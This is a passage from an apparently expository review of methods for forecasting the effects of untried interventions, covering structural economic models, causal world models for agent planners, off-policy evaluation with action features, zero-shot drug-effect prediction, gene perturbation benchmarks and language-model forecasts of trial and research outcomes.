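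For all children aged 12 to 15, the predicted attendance rates are within a percentage point of the actual ones. This is an easier test than predicting the change in attendance, since most of these children would have attended anyway. The model predicted the change well for girls but overestimated it for boys, and it did much worse for both sexes among children who were behind and had finished sixth grade. That subgroup contains only 66 girls and 96 boys, so its experimental effects are imprecise. The analysis covers only landless households. In the full sample, the experimental effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls.

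Todd and Wolpin point out in their 2023 article that because PROGRESA villages were chosen at random, a poor forecast must be due to the model and not to differences between the two groups. PROGRESA is therefore a stronger test than BART, where the researchers had no comparison group without the train.

After the test, Todd and Wolpin used the model for untried versions of the programme. It predicted that paying nothing before sixth grade and 43% more from then on would raise the gain in years of schooling by about a quarter at roughly the same cost. The experiment can't confirm this, since it tested only one schedule of payments.

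### New combinations in a controlled test

For a learned predictor, the equivalent question is whether separate mechanisms help it forecast actions missing from its training data. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this on seven small synthetic systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20, where the true outcome of every action can be calculated. At each step, every variable changes according to the previous values of a few others, plus noise. The models trained on 10,000 steps, and in about half of these a random intervention set one variable to a random value.

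Madapathi's main model has a small neural network for each variable and learns which other variables feed into each network. An action on a variable replaces that variable's network and leaves the rest unchanged. Madapathi compared this model with three others that treat the action as another input to one network.

A planner then used each model to choose among six candidate actions. It simulated three steps ahead, discarded any action it predicted would push a "safety" variable past a limit, and deferred if none remained. Some candidates set two variables at once, which never happened in training, though every value was within the training range.

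The score measures how often a planner breaks the limit, scaled so that a planner that knows the true equations scores 0 and one that assumes nothing changes scores 1. In one 10-variable system with ordinary one-variable actions, those two planners broke the limit in 3.7% and 37.7% of episodes. A planner using Madapathi's model broke it in 7.6%, for a score of about 0.11. The scores below are averages for two-variable actions.

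| Model used by the planner | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism per observed variable | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Best single-network model, with the action's direct effect imposed | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Best single-network model, without that help | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| One mechanism per learned hidden factor | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The second row uses a simple fix that overwrites the variables the action sets with their new values, so the model only has to predict the consequences. The fix removed more than half of the gap on the 10-variable systems. On one-variable actions, the separate mechanisms scored 0.25 against 0.31 for the best rival, a difference within the noise. Their advantage was clearer on the untried pairs, as expected if the mechanisms are modular, although even a model given the true connections scored 0.16 on the 10-variable systems.

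The model in the last row had the same structure but also had to learn its own variables from the observations, and it did worse than the models with no causal structure. The program applied an action on the third observed variable to the third hidden factor, but nothing in training made the two correspond. Likewise, the equations for the web service help only if "token lifetime" in the model is the setting that the agent changes.

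Madapathi also withdraws the main result of an earlier version, which claimed that his model had 36 times fewer safety violations than a Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models). When he re-ran the experiment, his model had learned no connections between variables in any run. The task didn't require any, because each action directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable. The unsafe values were outside the training range, so the Transformer had failed to extrapolate to action sizes it hadn't seen, not to trace an action's consequences. When he moved those values inside the range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

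The new result is more modest and better controlled, but the synthetic systems follow the same kind of equations that the main model assumes, which favours that model. The study includes no language models. It also tests new combinations of familiar values, so it provides little evidence about a value like 240 minutes.

### When an action changes more than one thing

Modularity can fail even if every equation fits the logs. Suppose a setup script makes tokens valid for twice the cache lifetime. The approver opens the configuration file when the lifetime is 60 minutes and reads an expiry time of 120 minutes. If the agent changes the lifetime to 240, the script changes the expiry time to 480, no token expires in the cache, and 2% of requests fail instead of the predicted 40%. The equations were right about the service as it was running, but the action replaced two of them, the one for cache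 lifetime and the one for token expiry. To find this out, the approver would have to read the script or check the file when the lifetime is different.

An action can also change quantities that the model treats as fixed. In the equations, nothing the agent does affects load. But if 40% of requests fail and users' devices send each failed request again, traffic rises by 40%, possibly beyond any load in the logs. Todd and Wolpin's 2003 model similarly treats child wages as fixed. If a subsidy takes many children out of work, employers may raise wages for those who remain, which draws some children back. When Todd and Wolpin raised child wages by 25% in the model, girls kept 85% of the predicted gain in schooling and boys only 69%. They chose 25% as an illustration because they did not know how employers would respond.

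The hardest omission to find is a variable that has never affected the outcome. Suppose 1,000 users log in each minute and the cache has room for 100,000 tokens. The cache holds 60,000 tokens if each lasts 60 minutes, but it would need room for 240,000 if each lasted 240 minutes. Models with and without a cache limit fit the existing logs equally well, so the approver can't use those logs to tell which is right. BART's unmeasured drawback for people on foot was an omission of this kind, and it showed up only after the trains were running.

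Researchers can rule out some bad models before acting. Heckman cites his 1989 work with Hotz on a job training experiment, which tested models against data from before the programme. The models that passed came close to the experiment's results. For the token cache, a similar check would compare the predicted ages of cached tokens with their recorded ages at 10, 30 and 60 minutes. It would catch a wrong ageing equation, but not a model that leaves out a cache limit or the setup script.

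## Predicting a new action from similar past ones

Writing equations for a system requires knowing its mechanisms, which are often unknown. McFadden's forecast for BART required less knowledge because the attributes he used to describe the train also described the ways people already travelled. The general method is to describe each action by a list of features. This makes it possible to predict a new action's effects without any records of that action, as long as past actions had its features.

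For the token cache, one candidate feature is the ratio of the cache lifetime to the time a token stays valid. If tokens are valid for 120 minutes, the proposed lifetime of 240 minutes has a ratio of 2. Suppose that for a few weeks last year the login server issued tokens valid for only 30 minutes, while the service kept caching them for 60. Those blocks also had a ratio of 2, and 40% of their requests failed. If requests fail equally often in blocks with the same ratio, the forecast for 240 minutes is also 40%. This method doesn't require an equation for how tokens age, but someone still has to decide that the ratio is the feature that matters.

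### Support for features instead of actions

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, state what this substitution requires. They study systems such as online shops, where a policy picks one of thousands of items to show each visitor and the logs contain no records for many of them. Ordinary weighting multiplies each recorded outcome by the chance that the new policy takes the recorded action, divided by the chance that the logging policy took it. Saito and Joachims use the chances of the features instead:

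w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

Here e is the list of features, π is the new policy and π₀ is the logging policy. The term p(e | x, π) is the sum of the probabilities, under π, of all the actions that could produce the features e in circumstance x. Statisticians call such a sum a marginal probability, hence the name marginalised importance weights.

The estimate is right on average under two conditions, even if the new policy chooses actions that the logging policy never took. Common embedding support, or positivity for features, requires that any features the new policy can produce in a given circumstance had a chance above zero there under the logging policy. No direct effect requires that, given the circumstance and the features, the choice of action makes no further difference to the outcome.

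Their toy example has three actions and three features. We can think of the actions as products and the features as price bands, which a pricing program assigns partly at random. The old policy never showed product 1, showed product 2 to 20% of visitors and showed product 3 to 80%. The new policy shows product 1 to 20% and product 2 to 80%. Every product sometimes appears in every price band, so the old policy covered all three bands. We added the purchase rates in the last column.

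| Price band | Share of visitors, old policy | Share of visitors, new policy | Weight | Visitors who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 10% |
| Middle | 45% | 25% | 0.56 | 20% |
| Low | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 40% |

Reweighting the old records gives 0.45 × 10% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.3 × 40%, so 21.5% of visitors would buy under the new policy. Ordinary weighting gives 16% because there are no records for product 1, so it in effect counts that product's sales as zero.

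### A missing feature

Suppose product 1 comes from a brand that customers distrust, so they buy it half as often at any price. At the prices the program sets, 13.75% of the visitors who see it would buy it, rather than 27.5%, and the true purchase rate under the new policy would be 18.75%. The estimate is still 21.5%, because the logs contain only products 2 and 3 and are unaffected by customers' distrust of product 1. Comparing products 2 and 3 at equal prices would not help either, unless customers also happened to trust one of their brands less than the other.

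If the shop added brand to the list of features, the new list would have no support and its weight would be undefined, because the distrusted brand never appears in the logs. A longer list makes it easier to believe that nothing else about the action matters, but harder to find past actions that match. Analysts face the same trade-off when they decide how many circumstances to adjust for.

The ratio of cache lifetime to token validity can fail in the same way. Suppose the cache has room for 100,000 tokens, as in the earlier example with 1,000 logins a minute, and drops the oldest when full. At a lifetime of 240 minutes, it would fill up, and no token would stay longer than 100 minutes. Tokens valid for 120 minutes would then never expire in the cache, and about 2% of requests would fail instead of the predicted 40%. The ratio leaves out the number of tokens the cache has to hold.

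Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the no-direct-effect condition is hard to confirm from logs. They prove that, when it fails, the error depends on how strongly the action affects the outcome other than through its features, and on how much the new policy differs from the old one. This is a problem for new actions, because a policy that chooses them differs greatly from the old one.

In a simulation with 1,000 actions, they removed up to 900 from the set the logging policy could choose. With the true weights, the method's error stayed about the same. With weights estimated from the logs, the method was still mostly better than its rivals, but the gap between it and the version with true weights grew as they removed more actions. The error of ordinary weighting fell even though its bias grew, because an estimate based on fewer actions varies less.

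In another simulation, each action had 20 yes-or-no features that together determined the outcome. Withholding four of them made the estimates more accurate, because using fewer features made the weights steadier and this outweighed the added bias. Analysts with small logs may therefore choose to leave out relevant features. This is reasonable when most actions have records, but the added bias doesn't shrink with more data.

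Saito and Joachims also tested their method on 100,000 records from an online fashion store with 240 items. It beat ordinary weighting in about 80% of resampled data sets when a separate procedure chose which features to keep. Without that procedure, it did about as well as ordinary weighting. The logging policy showed items uniformly at random, so the test did not cover items without records.

When nobody can define good features by hand, analysts can try to learn them. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) trains a model to predict outcomes from logged data and uses the model's intermediate values as the features of each action. This suits actions with few records. But if the model's only input about an action is its label, it can't learn anything about an action with no outcomes. Features for a new action have to come from a description that exists before anyone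 takes it.

### Learning from thousands of drugs

A drug has such a description, because chemists know its structure and biologists often know which proteins it acts on. *Zero-shot causal learning* (Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues, 2023) presents CaML (causal meta-learning), a method that uses these descriptions to predict what a new drug will do to a particular patient. "Zero-shot" means that the method has no records of anyone taking the drug.

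For each past drug, the researchers collect patients who took it and a sample of patients who did not, then use an existing method to estimate the drug's effect on each patient. The method essentially subtracts the predicted outcome without the drug from the recorded outcome with it. These estimates are noisy but right on average if the usual assumptions hold. The researchers then train a single neural network across all the drugs to predict the estimates from the drug's features w and the patient's history x. To predict a new drug's effect, they give the network that drug's features.

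The method requires unconfoundedness, consistency and positivity for every past drug. It also assumes that one function τ(w, x) gives the effects of all drugs, past and new. Two drugs with identical features must therefore have identical effects on the same patient, which is another form of the no-direct-effect condition. The effect must also change continuously with the features, and the features must follow a continuous distribution.

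Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a bound on the average error for new drugs. The bound shrinks as the number of past drugs grows, and it is tighter if drugs with similar features have similar effects. Adding patients per drug only reduces the noise in the training targets. Similarly, the web service's logs contain only three lifetimes to learn from, no matter how many blocks they cover. The bound also assumes that new drugs come from the same distribution as past ones, so it does not cover a drug that a planner chose because its forecast looked good.

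The larger of their two tests used insurance claims from 30.6 million patients in the United States and 745 drugs. The outcome was pancytopenia, a dangerous shortage of all types of blood cell, within 90 days of the first dose. For each withheld drug, they ranked patients by a method's predicted effect and scored the method by how much larger the drug's average effect was among the top 0.1% than among all patients.

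| Method | Records of the withheld drug used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CaML | none | 0.48 |
| Best of seven methods that learn one drug at a time | half | 0.47 |
| The other six | half | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Best rival without records of the drug | none | 0.40 |

CaML did as well as the best method that could learn from people who had taken the drug. It also beat the alternatives on pairs of withheld drugs, although it was trained only on single drugs and represented a pair by adding the two drugs' features.

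All the withheld drugs were already known to cause pancytopenia, and the score depends on ranking patients correctly for a given drug. The score therefore doesn't test whether CaML can tell a dangerous drug from a harmless one, which an approver would want to know. The drug features came from a large database of biomedical facts. Because doctors were already prescribing the withheld drugs, the database may have included facts about them that would be missing for a newly invented drug.

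The second test was to predict how 10,325 small molecules change gene activity in laboratory cells. The researchers could measure the same kind of cell with and without treatment, so they could compute the error directly. For the 50 genes that changed most, CaML's error was 3.56, compared with 3.78 for a baseline that always predicts the mean and 3.58 for the best earlier method. The improvement over the baseline was about 6%, much less impressive than the result on patients.

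### Hidden factors that an action shifts

CaML relies on features supplied in advance. In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) instead learn the features from measurements taken after the action, a task they call Rep4Ex. The records contain a numerical action, many measurements of the system and an outcome. The action shifts a few hidden factors, which determine the measurements and influence the outcome.

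The method first trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the measurements into a few numbers and reconstructs the measurements from them. Training also requires the average of these numbers to be a straight-line function of the action. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this constraint recovers the hidden factors up to an affine transformation (rescaling, mixing and shifting), which is enough to extrapolate.

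To deal with confounding, the researchers next predict the factors from the action and keep the part the action does not explain. They then fit the outcome to the factors and this leftover part together, a technique called control functions. For a new action, they extend the straight line relating the action to the factors to find where the factors would move, and average the predicted outcomes there.

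Suppose the web service's logs contain hundreds of server measurements but no token ages. Each extra minute of cache lifetime adds half a minute to the average token age, and outages at the login server can add several hours by delaying renewals. Because of these outages, some blocks with a 60-minute lifetime had an average token age of 120 minutes, the same as a 240-minute lifetime would produce on a normal day. The method can therefore learn what happens at that age, even though no block had a 240-minute lifetime. Outages may also cause failures directly, and the leftover part corrects for that.

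The straight line has to continue beyond the recorded lifetimes. It won't if the cache drops tokens after 100 minutes, and logs that stop at 60 minutes can't show this. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) points out that the method also requires the hidden factors to determine the measurements exactly, without noise. Saengkyongam and colleagues supported their theory with experiments on synthetic data, which they generated to follow the assumed structure.

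### Genes and drugs withheld from training

The largest body of tests on actions withheld from training comes from cell biology. Researchers turn a gene up or down, or add a drug, then measure how much RNA the cells make from each of thousands of genes. A model must predict the changes in these RNA levels for a treatment missing from its training data, which may target a new gene or pair of genes, or use a new drug. Because the experimenters decide which cells get which treatment, the main difficulty is the lack of data on the new treatment, not confounding.

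A perturbation is a deliberate change to a gene or the addition of a drug. According to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026), *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) found that a linear model fitted to the training perturbations could match or outperform deep networks on perturbations withheld from training. The deep networks included foundation models, which are large networks that had already trained on data from very many cells.

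Sharma and Zelezniak's own linear model predicts how perturbing a gene will affect a new cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing). It represents each gene by a short list of numbers, computed from the effects of perturbing that gene in other cell lines. An extended version can adapt to a new cell line after only ten measured perturbations. But the model has no numbers for a gene that nobody has perturbed in any cell line.

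In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared six predictors with three simple baselines on data from seven studies. One test used pairs of genes that experimenters had perturbed together in a leukaemia cell line. No test pair appeared in training, but sometimes one or both of its genes did, either alone or in another pair. Among the strongest 1% of significant changes in expression, the researchers counted how often the models predicted a rise where expression fell, or the reverse.

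| Genes of the pair that appear in training | Wrong direction among the strongest changes |
|---|---|
| Neither | about 36% |
| One | about 29% |
| Both | about 23% |

Guessing the direction of a change would be wrong about half the time, so the models had learned something even about pairs of unfamiliar genes, and more when they had data on the individual genes. Still, even with both genes in training, they predicted the wrong direction for nearly a quarter of the strongest changes. They also had trouble identifying which genes would change most. On average, fewer than 10 of every model's 50 top-ranked genes were among the 50 that had changed most. When neither gene was in training, two of the simple baselines had some of the best scores for direction and for ranking changes by size.

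### Why a lower average error can hide a worse forecast

For single genes, Mao and colleagues compared test genes picked at random with test genes whose proteins differed from those of the training genes. The mean squared error of the predicted changes was about 10% lower for the dissimilar genes, which made the harder test look easier. But the overlap between the predicted and actual top 50 genes was 23% lower, and the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 7% lower.

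Most genes hardly respond to a given perturbation. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction*, Piao, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that often 1 to 10% of genes change strongly, so the squared error comes mostly from the genes that do not respond. Suppose that 40 of 2,000 genes change by 1 unit and the rest do not change. A forecast of no change for any gene has a total squared error of 40. A second forecast predicts half the true change for each of the 40 genes and a change of 0.2 for each of the other 1,960. Its error is 40 × 0.25 + 1,960 × 0.04, or 88.4. The second forecast ranks all 40 affected genes at the top, but its error is more than twice as large.

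Training on squared error therefore pushes predictions towards no change, which Piao and colleagues call mean-collapse. Uncertainty about direction adds to this. If a change of 1 unit has an 80% chance of being upward and a 20% chance of being downward, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.6, although the actual change is always 1 unit in size. The lower error in VCBench may also have a simpler cause. The two test sets contain different genes, and if the dissimilar genes happened to have weaker effects, even a model that always predicts no change would have a lower error on them.

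Mao and colleagues also found that some models greatly underestimated the size of drug effects. The data covered 188 compounds in three cell lines, and the hardest test withheld compounds that shared no core chemical structure with those in training. Two models predicted the right direction for about 81% of the genes that changed significantly, but the overall size of their predicted changes was less than 30% of the real size. A linear baseline came closest to the right overall size but predicted the right direction only 49% of the time.

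Changing only a model's training objective can improve one kind of accuracy and worsen another. Mao and colleagues trained the same network on the same drug data with two objectives. When they replaced squared error with a measure that compares whole distributions of cells, the share of correct directions rose from 79.3% to 88.0%, but the overlap with the true top 50 genes fell from 14.4% to 4.4%. No model in the benchmark came first in all four types of task.

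More data didn't always help either. The researchers used training data from other studies of a leukaemia cell line to predict one laboratory's results on the same line. Adding one data set improved all six measures on average, but adding another from the same group of authors made all six worse. Pooling the studies gave the right direction of change for 57.4% of affected genes. Adjusting each study's expression levels first, using untreated cells as a reference, raised this to between 61.4% and 63.0%.

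### What newer models improve

Developers of newer models accept much of this criticism and argue that real gains appear with better training and better measures. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, tested how well a simple classifier could identify which gene the experimenters had perturbed. The classifier did worse with the internal representations of three foundation models than with a standard linear summary of the raw expression data. They conclude that general-purpose training can hide the small signal of a perturbation behind the much larger variation that all cells share. Their own model separates the two, and they report particularly strong gains on gene pairs absent from training.

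Piao and colleagues' model, AdaPert, targets mean-collapse by penalising predicted changes in genes that do not respond. It uses a text description of the perturbed gene to select related genes from a network of known biological relationships as the action's features. The table compares AdaPert with the best of six other methods on single genes absent from training, in the leukaemia cell line.

| Measure | AdaPert | Best rival |
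|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and measured changes | 0.619 | 0.580 |
| Telling perturbations apart (0.5 is chance) | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| Share of affected genes recovered, top 50 | 0.263 | 0.220 |
| Share of affected genes with the right direction | 0.867 | 0.843 |

The gains extend to the measures for affected genes, where average error is least informative. They are modest compared with the variation between perturbed genes, since the correlation of 0.619 has a standard deviation of 0.26 across genes. In a second cell line, a rival method distinguished perturbations better, scoring 0.688 against 0.663. None of the six rivals is a simple linear baseline, so the comparison doesn't answer Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

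*OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) used a network to predict the effects of 111 gene pairs, with data on each gene alone in training, and compared its predictions with the sum of the two measured single-gene effects. The network's predicted changes correlated better with the measured ones (0.853 against 0.833), and its average error in expression levels was 16% lower. The gain in correlation was larger for pairs whose joint effect differed most from the sum. But the sum was better at telling perturbations apart, and the two methods recovered affected genes about equally well (0.281 against 0.283).

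The usual way of scoring can make predictions look too accurate. Researchers compute a change in expression by subtracting the average of untreated cells. If they subtract the same average from the prediction and the measurement, any chance error in it makes the two look more alike. Bendidi and colleagues avoided this by splitting the cells in half and using separate untreated cells for each half. The split also shows how noisy the measurements are. In one test on single genes in a liver-derived cell line, changes measured in one half of the cells had a correlation of only 0.37 with those in the other half, so a low score does not always mean the model predicted poorly.

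Bendidi and colleagues tested their network on a line of embryonic stem cells that was new to it and had been measured with a different laboratory method. All five trained models, including theirs, had an average error at least ten times that of predicting no change, although the models' predicted changes still correlated positively with the real ones. The study did not test genes whose perturbation was absent from training.

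## How well language models predict untried interventions

CaML can predict the effect of a new drug only after someone turns the drug into a list of features. A language model can start from a written description, such as a medical trial protocol or a request to change a token lifetime. It returns a forecast even if nothing in its training text reports what the action does.

### What text can supply

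The login server's manual may state that tokens expire 120 minutes after the server issues them. Given that and a proposed cache lifetime of 240 minutes, a language model can calculate, as the approver did with her equations, that half of all requests would use expired tokens.

Without a description of the mechanism, a model can use analogous cases. For example, an engineer elsewhere may have described what happened when a different service cached session keys for longer than they stayed valid. Applying that account to the token cache assumes that the two services are alike in the ways that affect failures. Saito and Joachims had to make a similar assumption about products with the same features.

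Text can also supply base rates. If one in twenty configuration changes at web services causes an outage, 5% is a reasonable first estimate of the risk of an unfamiliar change. But that estimate is the same whether the change sets a lifetime to 61 minutes or 240.

A text can help a predictor tell worlds A and B apart only if it differs between them, as the manual would. General advice about caching wouldn't help, because it would be the same in both. Readers can't tell from a forecast alone which kind of text it is based on, and a manual for an older version of the login server could lead to a precise but wrong answer.

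### Two ways a test can mislead

To test forecasts of new actions, researchers need actions whose outcomes they know. Those outcomes may have been in the model's training text, in which case a high score shows recall, not prediction. Researchers try to prevent this by switching off web search and using results that are unpublished or appeared after the model's training cutoff.

A model can also score well while ignoring the action. Suppose a test covers configuration changes at many web services. Half of the services normally fail on 1% of requests and half on 9%, and each change raises or lowers the rate by half a percentage point. A model that always predicts a service's usual failure rate has a squared error more than 98% lower than one that always predicts 5%, but it gives the approver no information about the effect of a change, which is all they want to know.

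### Hiding the treatment

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measures how much a forecast depends on the action by hiding the action. The data come from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where sponsors post trial results. Koyun took completed phase 2 and phase 3 trials, which test treatments in patients, and compared the treated group in each with a group that received a placebo or another treatment, giving 9,996 comparisons from 7,207 trials. Nearly all the trials in the main test were randomised, so confounding is not a concern.

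The predictor has to forecast the difference in outcome rates between two groups in a trial. If 30% of treated patients recover and 20% of those on placebo do, the right answer is 0.10. The main test uses 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, from 655 trials that posted results in 2023 or later.

Koyun runs each predictor twice. The full version receives the whole description of the trial. The blind version receives the disease, the patients, the outcome measure and the type of comparison group, but nothing that names or describes the treatment. Interventional skill is the share of the blind version's squared error that the full version removes:

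interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A model that ignores the treatment scores zero, however accurate it is.

Koyun tested three language models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, giving them only what sponsors register about a trial's design. The fourth predictor was a conventional model made of many small decision trees, trained on 3,136 comparisons from earlier trials. The middle columns show how much of the squared error each version removes, compared with always predicting the average effect in the earlier trials.

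| Predictor | Treatment hidden | Treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

For Sonnet 5, the full version leaves 43% of the error and the blind version 54%, for a score of 1 − 43/54, or about 0.20. Even a perfect forecaster would score no more than about 0.82, because the results of finite trials vary by chance. Most of Sonnet 5's accuracy, and all of the registry model's, remains without any information about the treatment, so looking only at the "treatment shown" column would give the false impression that all four predict treatment effects.

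Most of the registry model's negative score came from the way the model compressed the treatment's description together with the rest of the text, so the score doesn't show that knowing the drug makes forecasts worse. When Koyun changed this, the score rose to between −0.05 and −0.01. Earlier trials of the same drug did not help either. For 246 comparisons, the training data included the same drug against the same type of comparison group, but correcting the blind forecast with those results gave a skill of −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.05). The registry records which drugs sponsors tested but not how the drugs work, and Koyun suggests that the language models' advantage comes from pharmacology in their training text.

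A trial's description can reveal something about the treatment even when the drug's name is hidden. For example, a trial for patients with ulcerative colitis who have never taken a biologic drug is probably testing an advanced therapy. From the blind descriptions, Haiku 4.5 identified the class of drug in 45% of comparisons and the exact drug in 21%, compared with 2% and 1% by chance. Predictions from the blind descriptions therefore already use some knowledge of the treatment, so interventional skill understates how much that knowledge contributes.

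The score also depends on which comparisons the test includes. In an earlier version of the data, 19 of 100 sampled pairs of groups were invalid, some because they compared two doses of the same drug. After Koyun corrected the pairing, Sonnet 5's skill fell from 0.39 to 0.27 in the test where its instructions included the group descriptions that sponsors post with their results.

Forecasts that ignore the treatment can still make a trial's results more precise. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) analysed a trial of whether free access to scientific papers increases citations. They had GPT-4o-mini predict which of two papers would get more citations, and used the predictions to correct for chance differences between the groups. In one setting, the gain in precision was comparable to adding nearly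 50% more papers. Bad predictions can't bias their estimate, because it still comes from the randomised comparison, but this also means the method requires a trial of the intervention.

### Swapping the groups and changing the drug

A forecast based on the treatment should change when the treatment changes. Koyun swapped the two groups in Sonnet 5's instructions, so the model had to forecast placebo minus drug. The sign of its forecast reversed in 86% of the 742 comparisons where the original forecast was not close to zero, compared with 7% for the registry model.

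This check is fairly easy to pass, because a model that always predicts that a drug beats a placebo by 10 points would reverse the sign of its prediction every time. Koyun's other check is more demanding because it replaces the drug with an unrelated one. The substitute was loratadine, an allergy medicine, in heart and metabolic trials, and ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, in all others. Sonnet 5's squared error was then 87% larger than when it had no information about the drug. The predicted effects also shrank, as Koyun had predicted in writing beforehand. Sonnet 5's forecasts therefore depend on which drug the description names.

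### When the results cannot have been in the training text

These checks can't show whether Sonnet 5 predicted the effects or recalled them. Its training data run to January 2026, and every trial in the main test finished or posted results before then. For Haiku 4.5, only five comparisons are late enough to rule out recall.

Llama 3.1 70B's training data end in December 2023. Koyun found 217 comparisons from 152 trials that finished and first posted results after that date, with no earlier publication. The model's interventional skill was 0.01 on these comparisons, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12, and 0.10 on the other 661. The model may have done better on the others because it had memorised some results, but the gap could also be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.24 to 0.06.

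A different version of the instructions doesn't settle the question. When Koyun added the posted group descriptions, Llama's skill was 0.09 on both the late trials and the rest, though the interval for the late trials still included zero. Those descriptions exist only after a trial has ended, so they would not be available for an action that nobody has taken, and some contain words such as "responded" that can hint at the result.

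The comparisons most relevant to untried actions are the 159 of the 217 late ones in which the drug's name did not appear in the earlier trials that Koyun used to train the registry model. Llama's skill on these was −0.01 (−0.15 to 0.11). On the other 58 it was 0.14, but the interval was wide (−0.13 to 0.34). The clearest evidence that a language model can predict a treatment's effect therefore comes from Sonnet 5, for which nobody can rule out exposure to the results. The evidence without that problem comes from an older, weaker model and is too imprecise to show much.

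### Which forecasts to trust

An approver could accept modest accuracy if there were a reliable way to tell which forecasts were good. Koyun asked each language model for a range that should contain the true difference 90% of the time. Sonnet 5's ranges contained it 70% of the time, and those of the other two models 58% and 59%. Koyun set the registry model's ranges from its errors on earlier trials. Those ranges contained the true difference in 87% of the later comparisons, but they were more than twice as wide as the language models'.

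Koyun also had the registry model answer only when its expected error was below a cut-off, which was chosen on earlier trials to keep the average error at 8 percentage points. The average error was 9.5 points on other trials from the same period and 10 points on the later trials. Expected error was still useful for ranking, since the quarter of later comparisons where it was lowest had an error of 8.3 points, against 13 overall. An approver could use such a score to sort proposals, but could not rely on it to keep the average error at the chosen level.

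### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

Medical trials are well documented and have a narrow set of outcomes. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on a much wider range of experiments. Specialists wrote 405 questions from papers published after 31 March 2025, covering 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. Half of the questions are about biology. Each question describes an experiment's setup and measurements and requires a prediction of the result, as a multiple choice, a short written answer or a number.

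They tested 15 models from six developers without web search:

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 235B and 32B |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek v3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B and 3.1 8B |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, o4-mini, o3 and o3-mini |

The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly. A separate group of human experts, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20% right. Multiple-choice questions make up 40% of the test. If each had four options and one right answer, guessing on those alone would give an average score of 10%. The models did best on multiple-choice questions and worst on questions with numerical answers. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions fell when Sehwag and colleagues removed the options.

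GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, so their training text could include a paper published that spring. But having it in the training text would have raised the scores, so that can't explain the low accuracy. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weaker evidence about models released since.

In the same study, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average when the specialists added background facts from earlier papers to the instructions. The models could already answer questions about more than 70% of these facts, yet most did better when the instructions repeated the known facts than when they included only the unknown ones. Accuracy usually fell when a model had to write its own background notes first. A language model may therefore have seen the right mechanism in its training text and still not apply it to a particular experiment. For example,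 it might correctly state the 120-minute expiry time but leave it out of a forecast for 240 minutes.

Models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least predictable and about 80% of those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their confidence in their answers was no better a guide to their accuracy. But the models were more accurate on questions that the experts rated more predictable.

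However, if the experts are right on 80% of their top-rated questions but only 20% overall, those questions can make up at most a quarter of the test. On the rest, an expert's main contribution is to warn that no forecast is very reliable.

### Results that nobody had published

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues study a simpler task, predicting which of two AI research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways to get around a chatbot's safety training, for example. A forecaster who ignores the ideas has no basis for choosing between them and can expect to be right about 50% of the time.

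The test has 1,585 pairs of ideas, with their results, that were extracted from conference papers and checked by people against those papers. At least one idea in each pair appeared after June 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. A search program gave the model summaries of related papers from before that date. No earlier paper could compare the two ideas directly, so the program searched for papers on their components, which makes this a test of prediction from analogous cases.

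With the summaries, GPT-4.1 chose correctly only 51.9% of the time, and reasoning models such as o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, its accuracy rose to 77%. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so the pairs contain no pattern simple enough for every model to learn.

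The system might still rely on superficial signs of success, such as a longer or more mathematical description. A language model proposed hundreds of possible signs, and 289 of them could be tested. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where a sign pointed to the better idea and on 68.5% of pairs where the sign pointed to the worse one. These signs contribute something to the system's accuracy but don't explain most of it.

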